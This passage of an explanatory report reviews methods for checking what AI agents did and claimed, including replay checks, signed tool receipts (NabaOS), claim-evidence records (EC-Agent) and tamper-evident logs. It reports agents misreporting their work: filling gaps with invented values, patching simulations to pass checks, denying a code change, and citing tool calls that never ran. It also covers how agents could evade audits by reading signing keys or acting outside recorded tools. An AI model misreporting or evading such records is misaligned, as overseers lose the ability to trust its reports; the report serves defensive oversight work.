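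The study does not show that the replay check alone caused the improvement. The verification variant also received templates and fixed interfaces for its programs, and Rodionov did not test verification without the prompts to simplify. The software around the agent also never forced the agent to run the check. In one game, the verification variant scored only 4.8 with GPT-5.5 at xhigh, although it scored between 48 and 100 on the same game in the other settings. Rodionov attributes the low score to tunnel vision in that run.

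The study also does not measure checks after each action. The verification variant's files included a program that predicts the next screen, takes one action and abandons the rest of the plan if the prediction is wrong. But none of the prompts mentioned it, so the agent had to decide whether to use it. All four variants received the same kind of screens. The replay check helped by exposing contradictions between the agent's theory of the game and the observations it already had, and did not provide new observations.

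The benefit may shrink as models improve. In a follow-up with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the verification variant scored 99.0 and the textual variant 92.3 at the xhigh reasoning setting. At the highest setting, both variants completed every level, scoring 98.8 and 96.0 respectively. The textual variant used less than a third as much computation there, by Rodionov's measure. Scores this close to 100 leave little room for a difference. GPT-5.6 Sol was also released after the games became public, so its training data may have included them.

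### Sensors and laboratory instruments

A reading is often the only way to find out whether a command to a physical device worked. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared way for agents to operate equipment such as microscopes and robot arms (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic describes a driver with simple "read" and "write" commands, such as getting or setting a temperature. The driver produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent may adjust, and which safety limits apply. These limits might cover a robot arm's speed and angles, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

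An agent can therefore read a device's state, but Anthropic's description includes no requirement to do so after each write. The specification itself may include one, but it was not yet public on 29 August, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the preview and its pilot projects by the technology company noze. For comparison, the IVI Foundation's *IVI Driver Core Specification* (2025), an existing standard for instrument drivers, lists querying the instrument's status on each call among its general requirements.

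A reading's usefulness depends on what it measures. If a heater's "get temperature" command returns the value the agent just set, this confirms only that the heater received the setting. A thermometer in the sample would show whether the sample is warm.

Early tests of the standard include checks by sensor. In Anthropic's own testing, Claude adjusted a laser, watched through a camera how the beam moved, and repeated this until it could write a script to align the laser without further reasoning. At QuEra, a quantum computer company, staff had written a script that followed the steps a person would take to restore a laser to its exact frequency, and it succeeded 58% of the time. Claude rewrote the script to read the instruments first and choose adjustments based on the readings. In a blind test with no agent involved, the new script succeeded in 695 of 700 attempts. The readings were probably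 important to the improvement, but Claude had also refined the script over hundreds of trials.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested checks that run before an action. They created six faults, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all of them before any device moved. This is the right kind of test, as noze says, but six faults are a small sample.

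A sensor can detect a failure without giving the agent the right explanation. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude responded to errors caused by bubbles by retrying in the same well, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well. Bubbles also disturb the liquid-level sensors and the final optical reading, so they can spoil both the experiment and the checks on it. In another pilot, by Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles directly, and the system suggested that staff spin the tube in a centrifuge. These results all come from Anthropic or its partners, and nobody else appears to have repeated them.

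### The cost of checking

Checks take time and computation. The verification variant in Rodionov's main study used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the textual one. The State-Centric Decision Process also needs more model calls per action than an agent that acts directly on its observations.

It can be cheaper to check less often. Suppose that an action takes one second and succeeds 95% of the time, as in the earlier ten-step example. The agent checks after every m actions, and the check takes c seconds and is always right. If it fails, the agent redoes all m actions. The average time per completed action is then

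(1 + c/m) ÷ 0.95^m seconds

If a check takes a tenth of a second, as a folder listing might, the agent should check after every action, which takes an average of about 1.2 seconds per action. If a check takes five seconds, as a call to a large model might, checking after every action raises the average to 6.3 seconds, while checking after every eighth action lowers it to 2.4 seconds. This assumes that the agent can safely redo its work. The agent should check before making a payment or messaging a stranger, even if the check is slow.

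Some equipment moves too fast for a model to check each step. Anthropic addresses this by letting the agent write a script that sends the commands on its own. The checks then have to be in the script, and the agent may not learn about a problem until the script has finished.

A reading can also be out of date by the time the agent uses it. If another program changes a shared folder once an hour on average, at random times, a listing has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong after five seconds and about a 15% chance after ten minutes. The State-Centric Decision Process has no general protection against this, because it removes a predicate from the list once it has passed and doesn't check it again. If someone restores report.txt after the agent has certified its deletion, the certified state still records the file as deleted. The AssistantBench version keeps copies of web pages and searches again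 if an action has returned only stored copies, but this guards more against running out of evidence than against using old evidence.

A runtime can reduce the risk of acting on an outdated reading by recording when each reading was taken and taking a new one just before any action that the agent can't undo. Some services accept an update only if the file or record hasn't changed since the agent last read it. An agent can also take a reading too soon after acting. For example, if it checks a heater before the heater has had time to warm up, it may conclude that a working command has failed.

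Finally, a check may measure something easier than the goal. In ScienceWorld, the judging model can accept "the location of the object is known" as soon as the agent enters a new room, even if the agent hasn't seen the object. Jeong and colleagues added this rule because agents otherwise got stuck when the object was in a closed container. In Rodionov's study, an agent could make its simulation match the recorded screens by patching in details it didn't understand, though the tool reported each patch as a warning.

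QuEra guarded against this when Claude tuned another part of its laser system. Claude reduced the remaining error from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts, but that was the number it was trying to reduce, so QuEra had a specialist tune the laser separately without seeing Claude's settings. QuEra then compared both sets of settings on a different instrument.

A demanding check can also lead an agent to make up values. On AssistantBench, Jeong and colleagues found that when the check required complete results, the agent filled the gaps with plausible values it had not found. It did better when it could pass on partial findings and mark them as uncertain.

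## NabaOS: receipts signed by the agent's runtime

The runtime performs every tool call, so it has a record of what each tool returned and can compare the agent's final message with that record before the user reads it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) proposes NabaOS, a system of this kind for personal assistants that handle email, calendars and money.

Suppose an assistant reports "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". To accept this, the user has to believe that the assistant searched the mailbox, that the search returned three emails, and that the emails concern the deadline. The runtime's record shows whether the search happened and how many emails it returned, but someone has to read the emails to tell whether they concern the deadline.

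### From the request to the labelled answer

When the user asks for messages from Alice, the runtime runs the search and stores a receipt for it. It then gives the model the user's request, the raw search output and the receipt's identifier, but not the signing key or the full receipt. An added instruction tells the model to list the factual claims in its answer, label each with the kind of evidence behind it, and cite a receipt. Ordinary software, called the verification engine, compares these claims with the stored receipts. The user sees the answer with one of five labels on each claim or paragraph, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded". Operators can have the runtime block an answer that contradicts a receipt, as Basu recommends for a trading bot.

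All of this happens after the agent has acted, so the receipts mainly help people judge its report. Each receipt has nine fields:

| Field | Contents in the email example | Covered by the signature? |
|---|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier | Yes |
| tool_name | email_search | Yes |
| input_hash | A hash of the search parameters | Yes |
| output_hash | A hash of the raw output | Yes |
| result_count | 3 | No |
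| facts | Sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" | No |
| timestamp_ms | The time of the call | Yes |
| duration_ms | 150 | No |
| signature | The result of the formula below | Not applicable |

The runtime calculates the signature as

signature = HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, SECRET_KEY)

HMAC-SHA256 is a shared-key authentication code, and the vertical bars join the fields into one string. Each tool has a small program that extracts the facts from its output.

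Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the signature formula doesn't include the count. Anyone who could edit a stored receipt could change the 3 to a 5, or replace Alice's name, and the signature would still be valid. The formula may simplify what the software does. If it doesn't, adding the missing fields would easily fix the problem. The runtime could also keep the raw output, check it against output_hash, and count the emails again.

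### Three emails reported as five

Suppose the search returns three emails and the model writes "Alice sent you 5 emails", labels this as direct tool output and cites the receipt. The engine finds the receipt and recalculates its authentication code, which matches. It then compares the model's 5 with the receipt's 3 and flags the claim. If the model had cited a search that never ran, the engine would have found no receipt with that identifier.

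The signature adds little here, because the engine would have caught the same error with an unsigned list of calls that the model couldn't write to. A signature becomes useful when the stored receipts could be altered, for example by an agent that can run commands on the same computer.

It also matters whether receipts pass through the model. ZeroClaw's *Tool Receipts*, the documentation of another agent runtime, describes a version of Basu's idea in which the runtime appends each receipt to the tool's result, so the model can copy it into its answer. The receipt's code covers the tool's name, its arguments, the whole result and the time. A model without the key can't produce a valid code for a call that never happened, but it can put a genuine receipt next to a false statement. The runtime can only recalculate the code from the exact result, so a valid receipt beside "Alice sent you 5 emails"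 shows that the search ran, but not that the number is right.

Receipts can also show that an agent did something it denies doing. For example, OpenAI's agent denied a code change it had made. A receipt could show such a change only if the agent made it through a tool call that the runtime recorded.

Basu's receipt has no field for whether the call succeeded. The runtime issues one receipt per call, so a failed payment would also get a valid receipt, and the engine would detect the failure only if the extracted facts included the error. For the silent deletion of report.txt, the receipt would show that the runtime ran a command and got an empty output. If the agent had misspelled the filename, only input_hash would reveal the mistake. An auditor who knew the correct command could hash it and compare the two hashes, but the engine doesn't make this check.

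### Six kinds of claim

Basu takes the classification of claims from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that sorts knowledge by its source.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the engine checks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output | "Alice sent you 3 emails" | The receipt's signature, count and facts |
| Inference | "Alice seems worried about the deadline" | That the premises exist, such as emails from Alice |
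| Comparison | "Alice writes more often than Bob" | That the comparison is valid |
| Outside source | "Interest rates are expected to rise, according to Reuters" | That the agent fetched a page from Reuters |
| Absence | "No emails matched your search" | That the search returned nothing |
| Ungrounded | A claim with no evidence from any tool | Nothing; the engine flags the claim |

The labels are useful because many good answers contain inferences. A system limited to "verified" and "unverified" would have to present Alice's worry as either a fact or an error. With the inference label, readers can decide how much weight to give the worry.

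But only the check on direct output tests whether the evidence supports the claim. "Alice is delighted about the deadline" would pass the inference check as easily as "Alice is worried", because emails from Alice exist in both cases. A Reuters page that the agent fetched may not support its claim, since the page may predict falling rates. If the agent misspelled Alice's name as "Alcie", the search would return nothing and the engine would confirm that there are no emails from Alice. Basu's step-by-step protocol doesn't explain how the engine would check a comparison.

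In the browser experiment, Llama logged itself out and reported that the Login link indicated a successful login. The link was on the page, so that premise would pass NabaOS's check. At best, the user would see the claim of a successful login labeled as the agent's inference.

The engine also relies on the model to label its own claims. Basu found that Claude followed the labelling instruction about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open-weight models 85%. The engine treats an answer without labels as entirely ungrounded, so roughly one answer in ten would get the lowest label even if it was accurate. A worse problem, which Basu acknowledges, would be a model that always labelled its guesses as tool output. The engine could still catch wrong counts and invented receipts, but it could detect disguised inferences only by comparing their wording with the facts in the receipt.

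### When the runtime does not control the tools

Some companies offer agents that browse the web and run programs on the company's systems. A user's runtime receives only the final result, so it can't issue receipts for the steps. NabaOS then checks the result instead. It fetches every web address the agent cites and looks for pages that don't exist or that differ from the agent's description. It reruns calculations and code that should give the same answer each time. It also checks that the output has the expected format and that its dates are plausible. For important claims, it consults another source. If the agent reports that a share closed at $150 and a separate financial service gives $148.50, the runtime flags the difference.

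These checks take 200 to 500 milliseconds because they need the network. They also observe the environment rather than the agent's actions. If a cited page exists and matches the description, the claim about the page is probably right even if the agent never opened it. If the page has changed since the agent read it, the runtime could flag a citation that was accurate at the time.

### The results on 1,800 constructed answers

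To test NabaOS, Basu built a benchmark of 1,800 scenarios, divided equally among English, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Spanish. Each has a user's request, simulated tool outputs and an agent's answer. Basu put errors into 1,200 of the answers and left 600 correct.

| Method | Errors detected | Correct answers flagged | Added time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NabaOS | 91% | 4% | 12 ms |
| Classifier trained on features of the answer | 68% | 10% | 50 ms |
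| Comparing the answer's meaning with the tool output | 52% | 18% | 1–2 s |
| Asking the model twice and comparing | 45% | 12% | 3–5 s |
| Pattern-matching rules | 35% | 8% | 2 ms |

Each of the six types of error had 200 cases. The last column gives the rate for the classifier, the alternative with the best overall result.

| Type of error | How Basu created it | NabaOS | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
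| Invented tool call | Cited an identifier that didn't exist | 94.2% | 65% |
| False absence | Replaced the answer with "no results found" | 91.3% | 60% |
| Wrong fact | Changed a name, price or similar value | 89.1% | 68% |
| Wrong count | Changed a number, such as three emails to five | 87.6% | 71% |
| Inference presented as fact | Worded a guess as if the tool had returned it | 82.3% | 72% |
| Invented source | Cited a page that the agent never fetched | 78.4% | 58% |

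NabaOS's detection rate varied little by language, from 92.8% in English to 88.7% in Chinese, while the classifier's fell from 72.4% to 55.1%. NabaOS's small variation makes sense because the receipt's count and facts are the same in every language. Basu attributes some of the misses in Chinese to large numbers, which Chinese groups in ten thousands.

The small share of false alarms matters more when agents make fewer mistakes. Two-thirds of the benchmark's answers contain an error, so about 98% of NabaOS's flags are correct. If only 5% of answers contained an error, little more than half of the flags would be correct.

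### Figures that do not fit together

The detection rates for the six error types average 87.15%, not the headline 91%. Each type has the same number of cases, so weighting can't explain the difference, which amounts to about 46 of the 1,200 errors. The rates for the four languages average 90.8%, close to the headline figure, but the two averages should match because each language contains the same six types in equal numbers.

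The alternatives' scores are also inconsistent. The classifier scores 68% in the main results but averages 65.7% by type and 62.6% by language. The pattern-matching rules drop from 35% to 24.5% when averaged by type. These inconsistencies make the exact figures hard to trust, but they don't reverse the comparison, because NabaOS leads the classifier by more than 20 points on every calculation.

A single pass through 200 cases can't produce any of NabaOS's six rates, because each case changes the rate by half a percentage point. For example, 188 detections would give 94.0% and 189 would give 94.5%, so 94.2% is impossible. Averaging over several runs or models would explain such figures, but Basu doesn't report doing so.

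The most puzzling result is that NabaOS missed 5.8% of invented tool calls. Basu calls their detection deterministic because the engine only has to look up an identifier. Every invented call cited an identifier that didn't exist, so a working lookup should have caught them all. Basu doesn't explain the misses, but perhaps the engine sometimes failed to find the identifier in the answer.

The low rate for invented sources is also odd. Basu blames network failures, but in these scenarios the agent had never fetched the page, and the missing receipt should have revealed this without a network connection. If the engine spent at least 200 milliseconds fetching a page in each of those 200 scenarios, the fetches alone would add 22 milliseconds to the average over all 1,800, so the reported average of 12 milliseconds can't include them.

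A more basic limitation is that Basu injected the errors instead of collecting them from working agents. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler. An agent that invents a tool call may write "I ran the search and found nothing new" without citing any identifier. Software then has to recognise that the sentence claims an action before it can look for a receipt. The paper is a preprint, and Basu, its only author, also designed the system and the benchmark.

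### A test with real tool calls

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) tries to recognise such sentences. A separate program between the agent and its tools signs a receipt for every call and records whether the call ran and whether it succeeded. A small language model then picks out sentences in the agent's answer that claim a completed action, and ordinary software looks for a receipt showing a successful action of that kind on the same target, such as a file or address.

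Maxwell tested this on 60 answers that two small models gave after real tool calls. Some of the calls were set up to fail, through rejected parameters, reported errors or crashes. The system caught 25 of the 26 unsupported answers but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. In six of these false alarms, the software didn't recognise the tool's name. In the other seven, the agent had honestly reported a failed attempt. Like the judges that Advani tested, a company that penalised agents for these flags would discourage honest reports of failure.

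Removing the receipts lowered the system's accuracy from 77% to 58%. But a general language model, Mistral NeMo, reached 80% when given the answer and a list of the executed calls. With only 60 cases, the difference between 77% and 80% could easily be due to chance. Maxwell's checker is much faster and doesn't need a graphics processor, but these results don't show that it judges answers better. Maxwell is also the paper's only author and was testing their own software.

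The false-alarm rate of 38% is far higher than Basu's 4%. The gap shows how much harder the task becomes when the agent's claims are ordinary prose, but it doesn't prove that NabaOS would do as badly on real answers, because the two tests use different systems and different errors.

It is also unclear whether the installable NabaOS software does what the paper describes. Maxwell, citing its public repository, states that the software doesn't check an agent's prose against tool receipts. The NabaOS manual describes a receipt for each executed step of a plan, with contents that vary by tool. But the manual's six main threats, such as malicious instructions and leaked passwords, don't include false reports of what a tool returned. Basu's detection rates therefore may not apply to the installable software.

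### Receipts and zero-knowledge proofs

Basu presents receipts as an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they ran a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. Researchers have applied these proofs to language models so customers can confirm which model produced an answer. By Basu's account, zkAgent, one such system for agents, takes minutes to prove a single query. Another, zkLLM, is thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

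NabaOS and zero-knowledge proofs detect different problems, which matters more than their difference in speed. Suppose the model receives three emails and writes that there are five. A zero-knowledge proof could show that this particular model, given this input, produced the word "five", but the proof would be valid even though the answer was wrong. NabaOS would catch the error by comparing the answer with the receipt, but it wouldn't notice if the operator had secretly substituted a cheaper model.

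Basu is right that a personal assistant's user usually cares more about the number of emails than about which model counted them. But with zero-knowledge proofs, the person checking doesn't have to trust the operator, an important advantage that Basu's comparison leaves out. *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, by o1Labs, which sells this technology, describes proving that an agent's workflow followed a public policy without revealing sensitive data. In principle, an operator could use the same method to prove that it had compared an answer with its receipts. Basu notes that receipts and zero-knowledge proofs can work together.

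NabaOS's receipts don't give an outsider this assurance, because they use a shared key. ZeroClaw states that a third party can't check its receipts. Public-key signatures would let outsiders verify receipts with little overhead. The IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft specification, not an adopted internet standard, uses them for this purpose. Outsiders would still have to trust the issuer to record the truth.

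### What has to be trusted

With NabaOS, the user has to trust the runtime, rather than the model, to record what a tool returned. The runtime determines when to issue a receipt, what to count and which facts to extract, and its operator could make it record something false. A mistake in the program that extracts facts from emails would also make the engine reject true claims or accept false ones.

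The record is complete only if every action goes through the runtime's tools. Maxwell warns that an agent with direct command-line access could act without producing a receipt. Basu's formula also doesn't link one receipt to the next, so if someone deleted a receipt, the signatures on the others would remain valid.

The key has to stay out of the agent's reach. An agent that can run programs under the same user account as the runtime may be able to read a key stored on disk, so Maxwell recommends a separate account or container for the signing program. ZeroClaw keeps the key only in memory and replaces it at every restart. This makes the key harder to steal, but nobody can verify earlier receipts after a restart, so they are a poor record for an auditor months later.

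Finally, the tool's output has to be correct. If the mail service's index is out of date and the search misses two of Alice's five emails, the runtime will sign a receipt for three, and an agent that reports three will have its claim marked "Fully Verified". In Basu's benchmark, 98.7% of claims with that label were correct, and Basu attributes most of the incorrect ones to errors in the tool's output.

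## EC-Agent: tying each claim to its evidence and its run

An agent can give a false answer with a genuine citation and an accurate log if the citation belongs to a different run. NabaOS might not catch this, because it signs the tool call but not the answer that cites it. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) proposes EC-Agent, a system that ties each claim to the passage it cites and to the run in which the agent made it. The runtime completes the record of these links only after the agent has answered, so it mainly helps people who check the answer later.

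### A genuine citation from the wrong run

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers' questions. In March the agent reads the returns policy, which allows 30 days, and tells a customer so. In June the shop shortens the period to 14 days. The agent opens the new policy for another customer but answers, "Customers have 30 days to return goods." A faulty program then attaches the citation from March to this answer.

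An auditor who checks the citation will find that the passage exists, is unaltered and supports the claim. The June log is also intact and shows that the agent opened the policy before it answered. Both checks pass even though the agent never saw the cited passage in June. To catch this, the auditor would also have to check whether the citation and the answer come from the same run.

Citations can also be wrong without any tampering. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which several agents search the web, take notes and write a report with citations. In one, Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its notes didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source. In AI-Q, 4% of extracts from single documents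 had errors, compared with 62% of sentences that summarised several documents.

### The joint record

EC-Agent first records where the claim appears. The runtime numbers the events in a run from zero, so in June the search might be event 0, opening the policy event 1, and the answer event 2. The claim "Customers have 30 days to return goods" starts at character 5 of the answer and ends just before character 43. EC-Agent stores this position and a hash of the claim. A program called the verifier later extracts those characters and rejects the record if they differ from the claim.

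For the source, EC-Agent stores the document's identifier, the position of the passage, its exact words and their hash. A list called the manifest identifies the version of the document and whether the agent had permission to read it. For the run, EC-Agent hashes all the events in order, up to and including the answer. It then combines everything in one hash, the joint digest:

D_joint = SHA-256(label ‖ D_exec ‖ h_c ‖ J(ρ_c) ‖ H_R ‖ H_m)

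SHA-256 is a standard hash function, J writes data in a fixed text format, and the double bars join the parts into one string.

| Part | What it contains | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| label | A fixed name for this kind of record | Passing off a hash made for another purpose as a joint digest |
| D_exec | A hash of the ordered events | Moving the claim to another run, or adding, deleting or reordering events |
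| h_c | A hash of the claim | Changing the claim's wording |
| ρ_c | The claim's event, field and position | Presenting words from elsewhere in the run as this claim |
| H_R | A hash of the list of cited passages | Swapping one passage for another |
| H_m | A hash of the manifest | Citing an old version or a document the agent wasn't allowed to read |

If someone puts the March passage into the June record, the verifier won't find it in the June policy. If someone attaches the whole March record to the June answer, the record's D_exec won't match the June events.

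Like any plain hash, the formula contains no secret key, so the auditor needs a copy of the original digest that nobody could have replaced. For example, the runtime could send a copy to the owner immediately after the run.

### 1,280 substitutions

Hu and colleagues tested EC-Agent on ten kinds of substitution, making 128 of each kind in valid records. EC-Agent detected 1,275 of the 1,280 substitutions and wrongly rejected about three valid records in a thousand. They also tested simpler systems on some of the same substitutions, and the table shows the share that each system detected.

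| What the researchers substituted | Citation and separate log | The same, with a shared run number | Joint record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | 18% | 23% | 99% |
| The cited passage | 73% | 76% | 100% |
| A record from another run | 63% | 95% | 99% |
| The order of events | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| The version of the source | 69% | 71% | 100% |

A shared run number would probably be enough for the shop, because the March citation would have the wrong number. Checking run numbers caught 121 of the 128 records from other runs, only six fewer than the joint record. But a run number doesn't show that the agent made a particular claim during that run. Someone could put a new claim beside June's citation and log, which would still have the right number. The joint record's largest advantage is in detecting this kind of substitution.

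The five misses are puzzling because a changed claim or run should always change the digest, so a check that compares hashes should catch it. Each miss came from a different kind of substitution, and Hu and colleagues don't explain them.

They also removed each of the system's seven properties in turn. Four are the links to the claim, the source, the order of events and the source's version. The other three are that the agent can't see the benchmark's answers during the run, a separate program can recheck the stored record, and rerunning the agent produces the same events. With one property removed, the system detected only 2% to 6% of the matching attacks, but it detected other attacks as well as before. This result is partly true by construction, since a verifier that no longer checks the order of events will miss a change in order. But it shows that none of the seven checks duplicates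 another.

Each test changed one association and left unrelated fields as they were, so the tests don't cover someone who rewrites the whole record and recalculates the digest. Outsiders also can't yet reproduce the headline figures from the released files, which include only one complete, replayable example containing two events.

### The cost of keeping the record

The added record takes 1,876 bytes per run, compared with 11,243 bytes for the events themselves. EC-Agent needs less than a millisecond to write and check it, and rechecking a stored record takes 1.3 milliseconds. Rerunning the agent takes about 17 seconds, roughly as long as the original task. It also requires actions that the agent can safely repeat, so it suits document searches much better than payments.

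Keeping records didn't change the agent's success rate, which was 71.4% with or without them in a test of 2,550 tasks. When the software let the agent stop searching as soon as it found a passage that appeared to support its claim, the agent needed 5.3 tool calls per task instead of 7.9 and succeeded slightly more often. The records therefore help only the auditor, but checking for support can help the agent if the check runs before it answers.

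### Valid records of unsupported claims

Suppose the June answer cites the June policy, which reads "Customers have 14 days to return goods," but the agent still says 30 days. The record has integrity because it correctly lists what the agent read and claimed, and in which run, so the verifier accepts it even though the passage contradicts the claim.

Hu and colleagues demonstrated this by making ten altered copies of each of 16 valid records. Nine of the ten had structural changes, such as an altered hash, reordered events or a citation to a different version, and EC-Agent rejected all 144 of these. In the tenth, the source didn't support the claim but shared enough words with it for EC-Agent to accept all 16 copies.

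In this test, the system used a simple rule to judge support. It accepted a claim if the passage contained the whole claim or at least half of its distinct words, ignoring one-letter words. "Customers have 30 days to return goods" shares six of its seven words with the June policy, so it would pass.

The main test on a fixed set of documents couldn't reveal this weakness. For each of 128 questions from HotpotQA, the software used the title of the top-ranked document as both the answer and the claim. The cited passage also contained the title, so all 128 records were valid and every claim passed the word-overlap rule, but the title matched the benchmark's answer in only 10 cases. Hu and colleagues present the test as a check that the protocol works, and it provides little evidence about the more complicated claims that agents normally make.

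Models often cite real sources that don't support what they write. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three models gave for unsolved biomedical questions, all with real identifiers. One grader found that 15.9% of the cited papers didn't support the claim and only 37.4% fully supported it. A second grader put the first figure at 10.6%. EC-Agent could produce a valid record for any of these citations, including those that don't support the claim.

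### A stronger check on support

EC-Agent has a stricter optional check, the "conflict-aware guard", which adds four requirements to the word-overlap rule. Every number and every name in the claim must appear in the passage. Dates and other time expressions must match. The claim and the passage also can't contain opposite words from a list of 23 pairs, such as "opened" and "closed". The guard would reject the June claim because the policy doesn't contain the number 30.

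To test it, two people judged 384 claim-passage pairs without seeing the system's verdicts, and a third person settled disagreements. In the table, false acceptance is the share of unsupported claims that a check accepted. F1 combines the share of accepted claims that were supported with the share of supported claims that were accepted, and a perfect check would score 1. This F1 differs from the word-overlap measure used earlier for question answering. The last two columns come from a separate test on types of failure held out of the guard's development, such as unfamiliar aliases and converted units.

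| Check | F1 | False acceptance | F1, unseen types | False acceptance, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid record only | 0.6762 | 0.9375 | not given | not given |
| Word overlap | 0.8019 | 0.3229 | 0.7783 | 0.3490 |
| Conflict-aware guard | 0.8865 | 0.0729 | 0.8679 | 0.0938 |
| Model trained to judge whether one text implies another | 0.8630 | 0.1458 | 0.8468 | 0.1562 |
| General language model as judge | 0.8831 | 0.1198 | 0.8661 | 0.1250 |

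An auditor who treated a valid record as proof of support would have accepted nearly 94% of the unsupported claims. The guard reduced this to about 7%, but it also rejected 15% of the supported claims.

The guard is much faster than the general language model, but not clearly more accurate. It takes 0.23 milliseconds per claim, compared with 0.73 seconds for the language model. The published rates imply that half of the 384 claims were supported, and that the guard made 42 mistakes and the language model 45. If the test on unseen failures was the same size, the guard made 49 mistakes on it and the language model 51. These differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

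Some errors get past all of the guard's requirements. If the source reads "Bob paid Alice $500" and the agent writes "Alice paid Bob $500", the words, names and numbers all match. The guard's list of opposites can also make it reject correct claims. As Hu and colleagues describe the rule, the guard would reject "The museum opened in 1987" if the source adds that the museum closed in 2004.

Fifteen of the 23 pairs are colours, so it is surprising that the guard did nearly as well on unseen failures, including contradictions in new wording. The researchers report only overall results for that test, so it is unclear which failures the guard caught.

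As with NabaOS, false alarms would matter more if errors were rarer. If one claim in ten were unsupported, about 59% of the claims the guard rejected would be supported, so an operator who used it to block answers would mostly block good ones.

A citation may support a claim without having helped produce it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then searches for a document to support the answer. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were of this kind. EC-Agent can show that a run included a passage before the agent made its claim, but not that the agent relied on it. This matters if the source later changes, because an agent that correctly answered "30 days" from memory in March would still give that answer in June.

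### If the recorder is wrong

EC-Agent assumes that the runtime and its logging software record events truthfully. Suppose that in June an outdated cache gives the agent the March policy, labeled as current. The recorder then stores the March policy's "30 days" as the text of the June policy, and the agent repeats it. The hashes, position and version match, and the passage supports the claim. Rerunning the agent with the same cache would give the same result. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which proposes records for tests of agents, acknowledges that no receipt system can detect a ground truth that is false but internally consistent.

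*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a runtime's own hashes don't prove that its log is true. The researchers made a coding agent's runtime write false entries in a log that it linked with hashes. The runtime left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence that the model had never written in another 14. The hashes verified in all 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the runtime.

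Records can also be wrong when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model requested several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model looked complete but were missing tool calls.

Dai and colleagues also tested a false observation that reached both the agent and its record. Their software changed a failing test result to a pass before the model or the record received it. A separate log of the messages to and from the model contained the same false result. But they had also logged the programs that ran on the computer, including the exit code, a number that signals whether a program succeeded or failed. That log exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and it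 raised no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

An independent observation of the environment can catch an error that EC-Agent's hashes would preserve. If the recorder can't be trusted, Hu and colleagues recommend adding a signed log made at the time of observation. But the signer also has to see the true state, since signing the cached policy would only confirm that the recorder received it.

Special hardware has a similar limit. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes that a component the operator didn't build confirm which platform wrote the log. This would make it harder for the operator to substitute different logging software, but the approved software could still receive an outdated page.

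Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommend naming the writer of each record before an audit begins. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the agent's chat window, and the mail gateway's record shows the delivery. The authorisation server, which issues the approvals, has no record of one for that email. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false, even though the agent's log is unaltered. The auditor can discover this only because the server keeps its own record. The service the agent calls could also provide such a record, as *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes.

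## Agent Flight Recorder: logs in which changes can be detected

EC-Agent's digest needs a safe outside copy, and NabaOS's receipts don't show whether a receipt has been deleted. A tamper-evident log links its entries so that one short hash depends on all of them, and someone outside the operator's control can keep that hash. The technique is much older than language-model agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for sealing the records of agents' runs, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

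### From a chain to a tree

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose an agent logs eight actions, and someone edits entry 3 to hide that the third action deleted a file. The hash of entry 3 no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. To hide the mismatch, the forger has to change entry 4, then entry 5, and so on up to entry 8. A computer can do this almost instantly, so the chain exposes a careful forger only if somebody else holds a copy of the original hash of entry 8.

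Checking one entry in a chain is also slow. To connect an early entry with the final hash of a million-entry chain, an auditor has to work through nearly the whole chain. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check an entry with far less data. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this with the new hashes until only one, the root, remains. In the table, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two hashes.

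| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4), h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6), h78 = H(h7 ‖ h8) |
| Groups of four | h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34), h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78) |
| Root | H(h1234 ‖ h5678) |

Editing entry 3 changes h3, h34, h1234 and the root. To prove that the original entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678 to get a root. If it matches the root the auditor already holds, the entry is genuine. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

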